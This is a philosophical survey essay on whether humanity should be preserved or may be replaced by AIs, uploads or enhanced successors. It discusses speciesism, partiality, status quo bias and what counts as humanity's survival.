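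Some humans want to collaborate with the aliens and others want to resist. Williams compares the resisters to Basques defending their identity against assimilation. They appeal to loyalty to their species. He says this is an ethical idea we already use but have never had to spell out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to a rival loyalty. The collaborators may share moral principles with the aliens, but those principles may not settle how the two species should live together. The species might be so different that the best solution would be a non-aggression pact.

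Williams then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who think moral principles must be acceptable to any rational being might have to agree. If they were reluctant, they could not rule out that their reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

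Singer replies, "I'm on the side that does what is right," though he finds it far-fetched that a fair judge would see no alternative to removing us. Savulescu suggests that self-interest could justify resistance even where morality did not. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because the question was whether an impartial morality could itself permit resistance. Savulescu also allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau admits that Singer openly accepts a conclusion that Williams thought would discredit the impartial approach, and doubts that argument will ever reconcile the two sides.

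The alien case is less of a problem for impartial morality than Williams suggests. Someone who thinks every person has a right to life, whatever their species, can oppose removing humans without any special loyalty to them. Utilitarians also have good reason to distrust anyone who claims that a whole population must be removed, given how often people have been wrong about this.

The case also involves removing people who exist and may well object. In the two-futures example, the last humans freely choose to have no children, so it is harder to say whom they would betray. Perhaps they would let down earlier generations who expected others to carry on their work. On most views, Basque speakers who raise their children in Spanish do not wrong anybody, but other Basque speakers may still feel let down.

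### Which attachments justify partiality

Savulescu rejects Williams's argument but has helped to look for a better one. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) starts from the ordinary idea that special relationships can make it permissible to favour someone. Suppose you can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or your brother drowning on the other. Many people think you may save your brother. But if a stranger of your own race were in your brother's place, your shared race would not justify leaving the other two to drown.

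The obvious explanation is that an attachment justifies partiality only if the attachment is itself valuable. John Cottingham proposed that partiality is acceptable if it belongs in any plausible plan for human flourishing. Pugh and colleagues object that racism would then be acceptable if it turned out to help people flourish. They prefer to require the relationship to have final value.

The burning building case does not show that our relationship with other humans passes this test. If everyone inside were permanently unconscious, we would be much less eager to risk lives to save them, so our concern seems to be mainly for persons. Pugh and colleagues think that if we could save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien with all of a person's capacities, we ought to save the alien. To test loyalty to humans, we need a choice between a human person and an alien person,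 and in that case it seems permissible to save the human.

To explain why, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* applies the philosopher Thomas Hurka's view of national partiality. On this view, partiality rests on a shared history and on the good that people have produced together. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades, but because that history was evil, it gives him no reason to favour them. A perfect replica of a man's wife would have all her good qualities but no shared history with him.

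Humans plausibly meet both conditions. Together they have developed the capacities that make them persons, and no other species shares that history. They have also produced science and art in the process. This gives some support to Cohen's remark that one reason to preserve human beings is that they "are us".

This argument has several weaknesses. Humans have also done terrible things, and the three philosophers assume that the good outweighs them, which pessimists such as David Benatar deny. Most humans have never met each other, so they share much less than spouses or even compatriots do. Pugh and colleagues report that Cottingham and Scheffler both doubt that this kind of account can justify partiality for humanity at all. If it can't, the preference may be the prejudice that Singer says it is. If shared history is the basis for the preference, successors who worked with humans for long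 enough could come to share that history.

Even if the argument works, Pugh and colleagues think it gives only weak reasons. McMahan says partiality towards our species could justify doing at most "marginally more" for its members. Loyalty might then break a tie between a human person and an alien person, but could not lower the respect we owe to either. Pugh and colleagues also describe a stronger version, which would permit us to save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, though only up to a point.

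They mainly ask whether partiality can justify opposition to human enhancement, and they conclude that it can only set limits. Someone partial to humanity should welcome longer lives, which would preserve capacities that people now lose as they age. Moral enhancement might help people cooperate, and might be necessary if small groups acquired the means to destroy everyone. Partiality counts against an enhancement only if the enhancement would break the shared history that justifies the partiality, and it is hard to tell which changes would do that, since humans have always changed themselves. Partiality counts much more clearly against replacing humans, at least if their successors would have no part in that history.

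### The same dispute over AI

Matthew Barnett argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a speciesist assumption. According to that case, human extinction would mean losing a vast future, so even a slightly lower risk of it is worth a long delay. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would leave no civilisation behind. But AIs that displaced humans could build a civilisation across the galaxy. In his view, someone who thinks this displacement would be as great a loss as the asteroid must value the human species as a category.

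Barnett agrees that it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AI killed them. But he thinks delay could also be terrible for them, because AI might cure diseases and slow ageing. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people would die during a ten-year pause, about 8.3% of the world's population, and the comparison assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented all of these deaths from the start. Barnett weighs them against the benefit of reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. He leaves out future generations, but even so, a pause that reduced the risk by ten percentage points would save more lives than the delay would lose.

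Barnett's charge of speciesism applies to people who would favour delay even if they knew that the AIs would flourish. A utilitarian who is unsure whether AIs would have any welfare also has good reason to wait, and isn't open to this charge. Barnett accepts that such arguments are possible, but says that advocates of delay rarely rely on them.

In *why i am not a successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to justify a theory of moral value on which only biological humans counted. But Panickssery prefers humans anyway, as people prefer their own families, and would not kill or sterilise relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. Panickssery accepts gradual change, such as chimpanzees evolving into humans, if each generation comes from the previous one and has its endorsement. Panickssery contrasts this with a case in which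 chimpanzees breed llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

Panickssery says this preference is biologically hardwired. One reader replied that the urge to hurt one's opponents is hardwired too, and that people work hard to suppress it. This is a good reply, because we need to know whether a preference is worth keeping as well as where it came from. The family comparison partly answers it, since family relationships are clearly valuable, but Singer disputes that species membership is valuable in the same way.

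Killing or sterilising relatives would be wrong even if we had no special love for them. A closer comparison is a couple who could either have their own child or help create a happier child in a laboratory. Most people think the couple are allowed to have their own child, which supports the view that we are allowed to prefer our own kind.

### What loyalty permits and requires

If people are permitted but not required to favour humans, the last humans are free to make way for successors, as Shiller recommends. People who want to condemn voluntary replacement need the stronger claim that humans owe one another loyalty.

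Some partiality is a duty. A father who saved a stranger's child and let his own drown would have failed his child. But his child was relying on him, and nobody relies in this way on the last generation of humans to have children, unless we count people growing old with no one younger around. Duties of loyalty are easier to defend when other people would bear the consequences of breaking them. A government would betray people who were relying on it if it handed its powers to AIs without its citizens' consent, and so would a company that secretly built AIs to displace everyone.

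Loyalty most easily justifies refusing to create successors. Never existing harms nobody, so *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* allows that even weak reasons of partiality could justify this refusal, despite the impartial benefits of replacement. A reason that only breaks ties is far too weak to change which of our two futures is better, but people may still be permitted not to bring about the better one. This permission would have limits, since most people would not accept loyalty as an excuse for creating humans with miserable lives when we could have created happy successors.

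Being permitted not to create successors also doesn't give people the right to stop others from creating them. A couple who don't want children can't forbid their neighbours to have any. If new AIs threatened to displace everyone, people could object on the grounds of their own safety and their right to a say in what happens, and neither objection would depend on partiality for humans.

Loyalty permits much less once successors exist. Suppose that during a power cut, one generator can keep alive either ten humans in a hospital or ten digital minds with the same moral status. Loyalty can break the tie in favour of the humans. It would not justify saving the ten humans over twenty digital minds, or taking the generator if it belonged to the digital minds. Similarly, parents may spend their own money on their children's piano lessons, but they may not steal another child's medicine.

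If humans may favour their own kind when claims are equal, their digital successors may too, so loyalty alone can't settle who gets the generator. In a world with 10 billion humans and 100 billion successors, humans would usually lose if each side backed its own. Humans would be safer with rules that protected everyone's life and property, whatever their species.

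## Whether the preference for existing humanity is a bias

People might side with humans out of loyalty, but a simpler explanation is that they tend to prefer whatever they already have, even when it is no better than the alternatives, and humanity is what we already have. If this tendency produces the wish for a human-centred future, the wish is poor evidence about which future is better. This charge of bias doesn't depend on the comparison with racism, and it would apply equally to successors who wanted to preserve their own kind.

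### The evidence for status quo bias

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It describes a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose to pay more for the reliable service.

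The two groups may have had different needs, since a household used to power cuts might own a generator. An experiment with imaginary investments largely avoids this problem. Researchers asked people how they would invest an inheritance, and told some of them that much of the money was already in one of the options. Those people were much more likely to choose that option, although switching would have cost almost nothing.

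Preferring what one already has is not always a mistake. In another experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each student a swap. About 90% kept what they had, although by chance about half should have received the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. But they think someone making an ethical judgment has to judge which outcome is better, not just report what they like.

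One source of status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Psychologists asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Among those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it, compared with only 22% of those told that 400 people would die under the same programme. Descriptions of the two futures could mislead us in the same way. None of the people in either future exist yet, so we could describe either the 10^12 human lives or the 10^13 successor lives as the loss. But it sounds natural to say that the successor future loses the human lives and that the human future merely forgoes the successor lives.

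### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is for people who think that changing some quantity would make things worse. They consider whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse. If they think it would, they must believe that the present amount is better than anything near it. Most quantities can take many values, and few of those values are better than their neighbours, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present amount were one of them. People who can't explain why it would be have reason to suspect that they are biased.

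Human lifespan is a good example. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and wondered whether lifespans were already too long. But the Council did not want shorter lives, and it denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if both longer and shorter lives would be worse, the Council needs to give an argument for why the present length is best.

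We can also apply the test to the size of humanity. Suppose someone thinks it best for 10 billion humans to live in each century, and would regret either 9 billion or 11 billion, even if average welfare were the same. The total view favours 11 billion, and the average view is indifferent if past lives were about equally good. It is hard to think of a theory that favours exactly 10 billion.

People can sometimes pass the test by pointing to transition costs. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and we would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. That could justify leaving average height alone. Similarly, a shrinking population has fewer workers to support the old, and a growing one needs more houses. These problems might justify keeping the population steady for a few decades, but they are trivial over 10,000 years.

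Another possible defence is that evolution has already set human traits at the best level. This may be true of the size of the heart relative to the body, but natural selection favours traits whether or not they make anyone happy. People can also argue that change is risky. Bostrom and Ord answer by imagining a tribe of *Australopithecus*, extinct relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as literature, music and humour, or dangers such as nuclear weapons. Few of us would want to go back, but that reluctance might itself be status quo bias.

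The reversal test is less useful for replacement, because it isn't clear what the opposite of replacing humanity would be. One relevant quantity is the share of the world's persons who are human. As far as we know it is now 100%, so it can only fall. Someone who thinks a higher share is always better will think the present share is best, so there is no coincidence to explain. Bostrom and Ord also admit that their test is less decisive about very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think, and that people can meet its burden of proof in a way they overlooked.

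A more revealing test for replacement is to imagine that humans and successors had shared the Earth in equal numbers for a thousand years. Someone who wanted to keep the numbers equal would be favouring the status quo, but wanting the human share to rise would be favouring humans, which may be a prejudice but isn't status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord aim their double reversal test at people who defend the status quo by pointing to costs and risks. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise our intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and it seems clear that we should use it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so if we do nothing we will become cleverer than we ever were. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But letting it happen has the same result as using the therapy when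 there was never any poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if nobody has been poisoned.

We can construct a similar case about successors. Suppose human births fall so low that the population will halve, and people create artificial persons to keep their towns and universities going. When human births recover, few of us would want the artificial persons gone. This suggests that creating them would have been good even if births had never fallen. The case is weaker than the original because getting rid of persons would violate their rights, whereas Bostrom and Ord consider only consequences. It also supports adding successors to the human population, not ending humanity to make room for them.

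### Whether the preference can be rational

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) uses "status quo bias" for any tendency, rational or not, to prefer something because it is the status quo. Sometimes the fact that something is the status quo seems to give us no reason to prefer it. Suppose a genie offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, changing every sign and giving every driver vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would not see the fact that Britain now drives on the left as a reason to refuse.

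Things are different when the status quo contains something valuable. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children, and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish that the first ten had survived. If Cohen is right, we have a similar reason to prefer outcomes in which other valuable things survive, and we have it only because those things already exist.

This lets a conservative answer the reversal test. Nebel suggests that raising and lowering human intelligence could both damage existing ways of life, which would explain why both might seem bad. Suppose each point of intelligence is worth 1 unit, and any change destroys existing things worth 2 units. Gaining one point would then make things worse by 1, and losing one would make them worse by 3. But gaining ten points would make things better by 8, unless larger changes also destroyed more. Nebel therefore says that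 conservatism only partly rescues the opponents of enhancement, since their reason may not be strong enough.

Cohen thought Bostrom and Ord's test did not apply to his view, because they discuss only the value of consequences. Nebel disagrees, arguing that if we have reason to preserve valuable things, doing so can itself make an outcome better, just as a world may be better in one respect because people in it act justly.

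Nebel says that the paper offers no new argument for conservatism, so it can't persuade someone who doubts Cohen. It shows only that preferring the status quo is sometimes rational if Cohen is right. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, argues that Cohen's principle simply turns status quo bias into a theory. On that view, using the principle to defend the bias is circular.

But the experiments show only that people favour what they have, and critics need a further claim about value to show that this is a mistake. Nebel argues that critics can't avoid such a claim by saying that reasons depend on a person's own preferences. Someone could know all the facts, think clearly and still prefer the status quo. To call this person irrational, critics must assume that the existence of a valuable thing gives us no reason to keep it, and conservatives such as Cohen argue that it does.

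People in the experiments favoured their current electricity plan, which nobody thinks has final value. The same preference for what we already have would make us reluctant to replace humanity even if Cohen were wrong, so our reluctance alone is weak evidence that he is right.

However, people don't regret every loss equally. Sass imagines an office that is replaced by a slightly better one, and a good painting that an artist paints over to produce a great one. Crying over the office would be odd, unlike crying over the painting. A general preference for the status quo doesn't explain this difference, since both existed and were replaced by something better.

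In his 2015 Oxford lecture, *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations*, Scheffler replied that nobody who values anything can avoid such a bias. His reply assumes less than Nebel's argument, because even a utilitarian has attachments. But it defends the attachments, whereas Bostrom and Ord are criticising judgments about which outcome is better. The students in the mug experiment might reasonably have loved their mugs, but that would not have made the mugs better than other people's. Similarly, someone can be rationally attached to humanity and still be wrong to rank the human future above the successor future. Scheffler would say that the ranking need not determine what we have most reason to want, and the evidence of status quo bias doesn't show that he is wrong about that.

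### History and attachment

People who seem to favour the status quo may really care about history, which a maximiser can count towards a thing's value. Sass thinks that this doesn't explain every case. Suppose a town must choose between keeping its old cathedral and building a theme park. If our reason to keep the cathedral has a strength of 98 and our reason to build the park has a strength of 95, the town should keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and must choose between building the park and building a cathedral that would have just as much history by the time the park opened. Our reason to build the cathedral might have a strength of only 90, so the town should build the park. If the strength of our reasons to create things reflects how valuable they are, the town in the first case should keep the less valuable thing.

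Sass's explanation is that destroying the old cathedral would show disrespect for existing heritage, whereas failing to build a new one would not. A maximiser could say that existence itself adds value to the old cathedral. Sass finds this odd, because nobody thinks a cinema gains value merely by existing.

*Conservatism Reconsidered* describes a case called Mirrored Histories, in which one history ends with the destruction of a valuable thing and the other begins with its creation. We judge the two from outside, so neither is the status quo. We can also suppose that the chooser will live alongside the thing for a whole lifetime in either case, so their history with it can't explain a preference between the two. A preference for the second history therefore can't be status quo bias in the ordinary sense, but it might still come from loss aversion, since only the first history contains a loss.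 Quigley adds that someone who saw no difference between the histories would hardly seem insane, although Cohen thought that every sane person was conservative to some degree.

Quigley explains conservatism by attachment, which grows through familiarity. It hurts to lose things we have lived with, even if they have no special value, and this gives us a reason to keep them. Attachment can outlast its object and then fade, so we may have reason to restore something we have just lost but not something we lost long ago. Attachment can also form before its object exists. If someone has spent years designing a dream home, it would be better to build them that home than a slightly better one they had never imagined.

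Severing an attachment does harm, and Quigley thinks being disposed to form attachments is valuable. A maximiser can count both the harm and the value, so on this view conservatism and maximising don't ultimately conflict.

Two versions of an example help to separate these explanations. Suppose a town could get a slightly more beautiful sculpture, but only by melting down the one it has. The existing sculpture might have been finished this morning, with nobody yet attached to it, or it might have stood in the square for 300 years, with generations of couples marrying beside it.

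| View | New sculpture | Old sculpture | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising, with history counted as value | Replace | Keep if its history outweighs the extra beauty | Keep if its history outweighs the successors' extra welfare |
| Sass's conservatism | Replace | Keep | Keep, if ending humanity would disrespect its heritage |
| Cohen's conservatism, which Mirrored Histories supports | Keep | Keep | Keep |
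| Quigley's attachment view | Replace | Keep while people are attached to it | Keep while people are attached to it |

All four views allow replacement if the improvement is large enough. They disagree most clearly about the new sculpture. Few people would object if the sculptor melted it down to make a better one, which counts against Cohen's view. But if it is reasonable to cry over a good painting that an artist has just painted over, we may have reason to regret losing something even if it doesn't have a long history.

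Suppose people learn that someone secretly swapped the old sculpture for a more beautiful one last year, and that they could recover the original by melting down the replacement. The replacement is now the status quo, so people who want the original back must value its history or be attached to it. Likewise, someone who would want humanity back after successors had replaced it isn't just favouring whatever exists.

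These explanations therefore help to answer the charge of bias, but they may not give humanity much protection. On Quigley's view, a maximiser counts the pain of losing humanity against the successor future. Suppose that future halved the welfare of the 10 billion last humans, from 80 to 40. The loss would be 4 × 10^11 units, about 0.05% of the gap between the two futures. The value of human history could add to this loss, but nobody has said by how much. Successors who looked after our cathedrals and read our books might also preserve much of that value.

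### What people say in surveys

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst. But when asked which difference in badness was greater, just under a quarter of the main British sample chose the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone. The rest chose the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80%.

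The answers changed when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. Nearly half then thought the step to extinction was the greater one. The proportion rose to about three quarters when people were told that survivors would go on to build a far better world. Many people therefore seem to care about humanity's future, but thinking about billions of deaths distracts them from it. Their answers depended on how good that future would be, which a simple preference for the status quo would not predict.

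None of these outcomes included successors. Respondents to the Effective Altruism Survey, which covers a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have answered a more direct question about successors. In one year, about 47% disagreed and 22.2% agreed that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed. Highly engaged members were almost evenly divided.

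We can't tell from these answers who would want successors to replace humans. Someone could agree because they expect digital minds to be very numerous, and still want humans to survive. A person who disagrees because they doubt that computers can be conscious might still be happy for conscious successors to replace us. Members of this movement are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

Even a survey that asked directly about replacement would show only how common a preference was, not whether it was justified, since most people might share a bias. Researchers could learn more about where the preference comes from by telling half the participants in an experiment that humans have always inhabited a planet and that artificial beings might replace them, and telling the other half the reverse. If each group preferred the existing inhabitants, the status quo would be influencing their answers.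 If both groups preferred the humans, loyalty to humans would be a better explanation. But on Nebel's account, people who favoured the existing inhabitants might still have had a good reason.

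## What must continue for humanity to be preserved

People who want humanity to survive may mean a biological species, the people now alive and their descendants, a chain of communities that hand down languages and traditions, or a set of values and abilities. Nobody has yet had to choose among these, because all four have existed together for as long as there have been human societies.

New technology could separate them. Gradual enhancement would use drugs or genetic changes to make each generation a little healthier or cleverer than the last. Uploading would transfer a person's mind to a computer that reproduced the workings of their brain. Artificial heirs would be AIs that had learned from human culture but were not copies of anyone. The table compares these cases on the assumption that no unaltered humans remain in the end.

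| What "humanity" names | Gradual enhancement | Uploaded minds | Artificial heirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological species | Survives until our descendants form a new species | Lost | Lost |
| People now alive and their descendants | Survives | Survives if an upload is the same person as the original | Lost, unless AIs can be descendants |
| A chain of communities and traditions | Survives if each generation inherits from the last | Survives if uploads keep their communities going | Survives if AIs join the communities and carry them on |
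| A set of values and abilities | Survives if the enhanced people keep them | Survives if the uploads keep them | Survives if the AIs have them |

In the two-futures case, preserving humanity requires giving up 8.2 × 10^14 units of welfare if the species itself must continue. If it is human values that must continue, there might be no need to give up any welfare, because successors who held those values would be carrying humanity on.

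### Testing the biological answer

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns starts from the dictionary definition of humanity as all living humans. On this definition, humanity will become extinct when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. She doubts that this is what most people care about and considers cases in which the species survives but something important seems to have ended.

At the end of *On the survival of humanity*, Frick imagines that humans go on existing, but that each generation starts from nothing and never learns that earlier ones existed. The species survives, he says, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". If each generation lasted 80 years, the human future would contain 125 separate histories, each no longer than one life. If everyone's welfare somehow stayed at 80, the total would still be 8 × 10^13, so neither the total view nor a biological definition could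 explain what had gone wrong. But Frick says only that a lot is lost, and someone could agree with him and still prefer these isolated generations to having no humans at all. The case therefore shows that we care about more than the survival of the species, but it doesn't show that the species' survival is unimportant.

Finneron-Burns adds three cases of her own. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. She thinks humanity has ended in all three cases, although humans still exist. She concludes that we should define humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing".

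This definition seems to combine two questions: whether humanity still exists and whether it is in a condition worth preserving. People living under a world tyranny are surely still part of humanity, and have a claim on anyone who could free them. If the virus wore off after fifty years and people began to talk and write again, we would say that humanity had recovered, not that it had died out and a second humanity had begun. Finneron-Burns sees the same ambiguity in Frick, who wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state but doesn't say whether it would end, or only lose its value, if the flourishing stopped. It is more natural to say that humanity would only lose its value.

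She also asks how Frick can say that valuing humanity doesn't commit us to creating more of it. People can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes. But humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow. This comparison helps Frick more than it harms him, because someone who values a forest has reason to plant enough trees to keep it going, but no reason to plant as many as the land will hold. Nobody can say exactly how many trees a forest needs or how many people humanity needs, but billions of people are clearly enough.

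If humanity is more than the individuals in it, preserving it can conflict with human welfare even when no successors are involved. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change, where people might prolong humanity's future but make their own lives worse by giving up meat, travel and washing machines. In an extreme case, the sacrifice might cause real suffering, and she isn't sure humanity's value could justify that.

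The most disputed part of her definition is the requirement of human bodies. Uploads or advanced AIs might reason, make discoveries and flourish, perhaps for longer than we can and without physical pain. She excludes them for the reason Williams gives, that it can matter to us that humans are the ones doing these things because we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, replies that we would first need a good reason why this kinship should matter, especially if it is to guide policy. A definition can't provide that reason, but the arguments from attachment and loyalty are meant to.

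Finneron-Burns goes further and says that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Her definition doesn't support this, because kinship may explain why we would prefer humans to machines, but not why a world of flourishing machines would be no better than an empty one.

### Extinction with and without successors

Some of these cases fit Torres's distinction between terminal extinction, in which the species ends, and final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) adds a third kind, normative extinction, in which our successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Suppose someone tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because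 the AI has succeeded us. It is also normative extinction if the AI does nothing except make paperclips.

People who think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved don't need these distinctions. If an AI violently killed everyone, they would think it equally bad whether or not the AI survived to pursue its own goals. They would see nothing bad in everyone dying peacefully of old age, with or without successors.

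On the total view, whether terminal or normative extinction is bad depends on how much welfare the successors have. Someone who loves the species will always regard terminal extinction as a loss, though good successors might be some consolation.

Those who want humans to die out also disagree about successors. A pessimist who thinks existence is worse than nonexistence should want final extinction, since existing would be bad for successors too. Some radical environmentalists want *Homo sapiens* to disappear because it harms other living things. They should not object to successors who left the rest of nature alone.

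Other writers define "humanity" so broadly that terminal extinction need not count as human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord extends it to any new kinds of moral agent we create. Bostrom's definition seems too broad on its own, since it would include the paperclip AI, which is intelligent and comes from Earth. He avoids calling that outcome a success because his definition of existential risk also covers the permanent loss of intelligent life's potential for desirable development.

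This concern for potential can be a reason against keeping humanity as it is. Torres quotes Ord's remark that preserving humanity for ever as it is now "may also squander our legacy", and Bostrom's view that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. If the humans in our two-futures case stay much the same for 100 centuries, someone who loves the species could be delighted, while Ord and Bostrom might think humanity had failed.

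Torres therefore classifies many transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biology, as "pro-extinctionist", arguing that they are largely indifferent to what happens to *Homo sapiens* once posthumans exist, and that the species would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans. The label is fair for those who say that humans should die out, but less fair for those who merely accept a broad definition of humanity, because thinking that humanity could survive in other beings doesn't commit them to getting rid of existing humans.

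### Improving and replacing

In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres uses a separate term, "phyletic extinction", for *Homo sapiens* turning into a new posthuman species. This could happen without any unusual deaths, and perhaps without anyone noticing a moment when humanity ended.

Cohen thought we should be wary of such changes even in one person. He imagined a man, much of him already artificial, looking over his own body and replacing the defective bits, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen called this ghastly, and took our reaction to show that everyone is conservative to some degree. But hardly anyone finds an artificial hip ghastly. Perhaps we react to the number of replacements, to the replacement of brain tissue, or to the way the man inspects himself as if he were checking stock.

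Cohen also considered using genetics to eliminate envy. He said he would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, turn these remarks into an argument against enhancement, which they think has an advantage over more familiar ones. People who defend human nature usually have to explain why the results of a blind evolutionary process deserve protection. Cohen doesn't need to say our nature is special. If we had evolved differently, we would have had the same reason to conserve that other nature.

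Their main reply is that improving something is different from replacing it. An adulterer who leaves his wife for someone more charming treats her as replaceable. But suppose Charles's pathological envy is damaging his marriage to Charlotte. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug to reduce the envy. Charlotte can want him to take it because she loves him. Parents also accept their children as they are while trying to help them become better people. So wanting to improve humans need not express contempt for them.

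The example shows that people can have good conservative reasons to alter themselves, since Charles gives up his envy to keep something he values more. But it isn't a full reply to Cohen, who was talking about removing envy from everyone, because Charles can lose his envy without changing the human package. Pugh and colleagues add that Cohen put justice before conservatism, and that his objection to inequalities due to bad luck might require some genetic enhancement, since nobody chooses their genes.

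Whether a change would preserve something, including humanity, seems to depend on whether the thing keeps its form and function and whether people can still see its history as continuous. Cohen wanted All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is", and Pugh and colleagues call changes that respect existing value in this way "organic". The speed of a change doesn't determine whether it is organic. Builders could put electricity into an old college in a week without harming its identity, but a glass tower in the middle of the quad would spoil it even if they took a century to finish it.

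Average IQ scores have risen over several generations, and few people regret it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has suggested that ensuring all babies were girls might qualify as an enhancement, but a conservative could oppose that even if it led to a better outcome, because it would make human life so different. The idea of organic change is hard to apply to cases between these extremes, and Pugh and colleagues admit that they haven't fully explained it.

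### Whether small improvements add up

The comparison with marriage is limited. Charles remains the same man after the drug removes his envy, whereas parents who choose genes that make their descendants less envious eventually die and are replaced by different people, as in every generation. Whether this improves humanity or replaces it therefore depends on what "humanity" refers to.

Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the previous generation's traits and customs, and nothing it drops ever returns. This is probably less change than separates us from our grandparents. But after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, people would have kept less than 2% of what we have now.

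If humanity is a chain of overlapping connections, it could survive this. An old woman may remember almost nothing of being four, but she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and so on back to childhood. Many philosophers think such connections are enough to make her the same person, and the same might be true of a community. If humanity is a set of values, it survives only if those values are in the remaining 2%. If humanity means the people now alive and their descendants, it survives whatever is lost. But by that definition it would also have survived in Wells's Eloi, and few people who want humanity to last would want that.

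Conservatives face a further problem, because it is hard to object to the whole series of improvements without objecting to individual steps. Suppose that humans have 100 features, that replacing any one of them with something better adds 0.5 units of value, and that losing humanity subtracts 60 units. Replacing all 100 features adds 50 units and subtracts 60, so it is a mistake. If the loss is spread evenly, each replacement adds 0.5 units and subtracts 0.6, so even the first is a mistake. If the whole loss comes at a single step, replacing one particular feature ends humanity, although replacing the one before it did no harm.

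More plausibly, some features are much more central than others. Suppose ten features account for 50 of the 60 units and the other ninety account for 10. Replacing the ninety gains 45 units and loses 10, which is well worth it, but replacing the ten gains 5 and loses 50. Conservatives could then welcome a great deal of enhancement without letting it become a replacement. But they would need to say which features are central. Cohen's remark about a package doesn't identify them, and people would disagree about whether envy, ageing or having two sexes are among them.

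### Whether an AI could be one of us

Sauchelli addresses the question by asking what kind of thing each of us is. We are biological organisms according to animalism, but minds according to the psychological approach, and minds persist through such things as memory, character and consciousness. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories went with it, you would go too. This supports the psychological approach, since most of your body would stay behind.

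An animalist who counts only members of *Homo sapiens* as "us" must exclude any species that evolved from humans, even if its members spoke our languages and enjoyed our books. Sauchelli therefore considers a broader version of animalism that includes later species with the right connections to ours, by descent and perhaps by culture. Even on this version, no AI without a biological body could be one of us.

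The broader version gives a strange result in a case much like Cohen's. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. They remember their earlier lives and might later regain bodies like ours. The animalist has to call this our extinction, but Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree. Cohen's man may seem ghastly because he is chasing perfection, whereas these people are only trying to stay alive.

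On the psychological approach, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, an ordinary computer can't be one of us, though a machine with a biological brain might be. Functionalists hold that mental states are defined by what they do, not by what they are made of. If they are right, an AI with the appropriate kind of consciousness and mental continuity could be one of us. Sauchelli imagines AIs that try to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster and fail. A functionalist might count the surviving AIs as some of us.

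This approach can also identify dangers that a biological definition would miss. If our survival depends on memory, an event that wiped everyone's memories could end our existence even if every body stayed alive. In Frick's case of disconnected generations, by contrast, each person keeps their own memories for life, so the individuals persist as usual but the connection between generations is lost.

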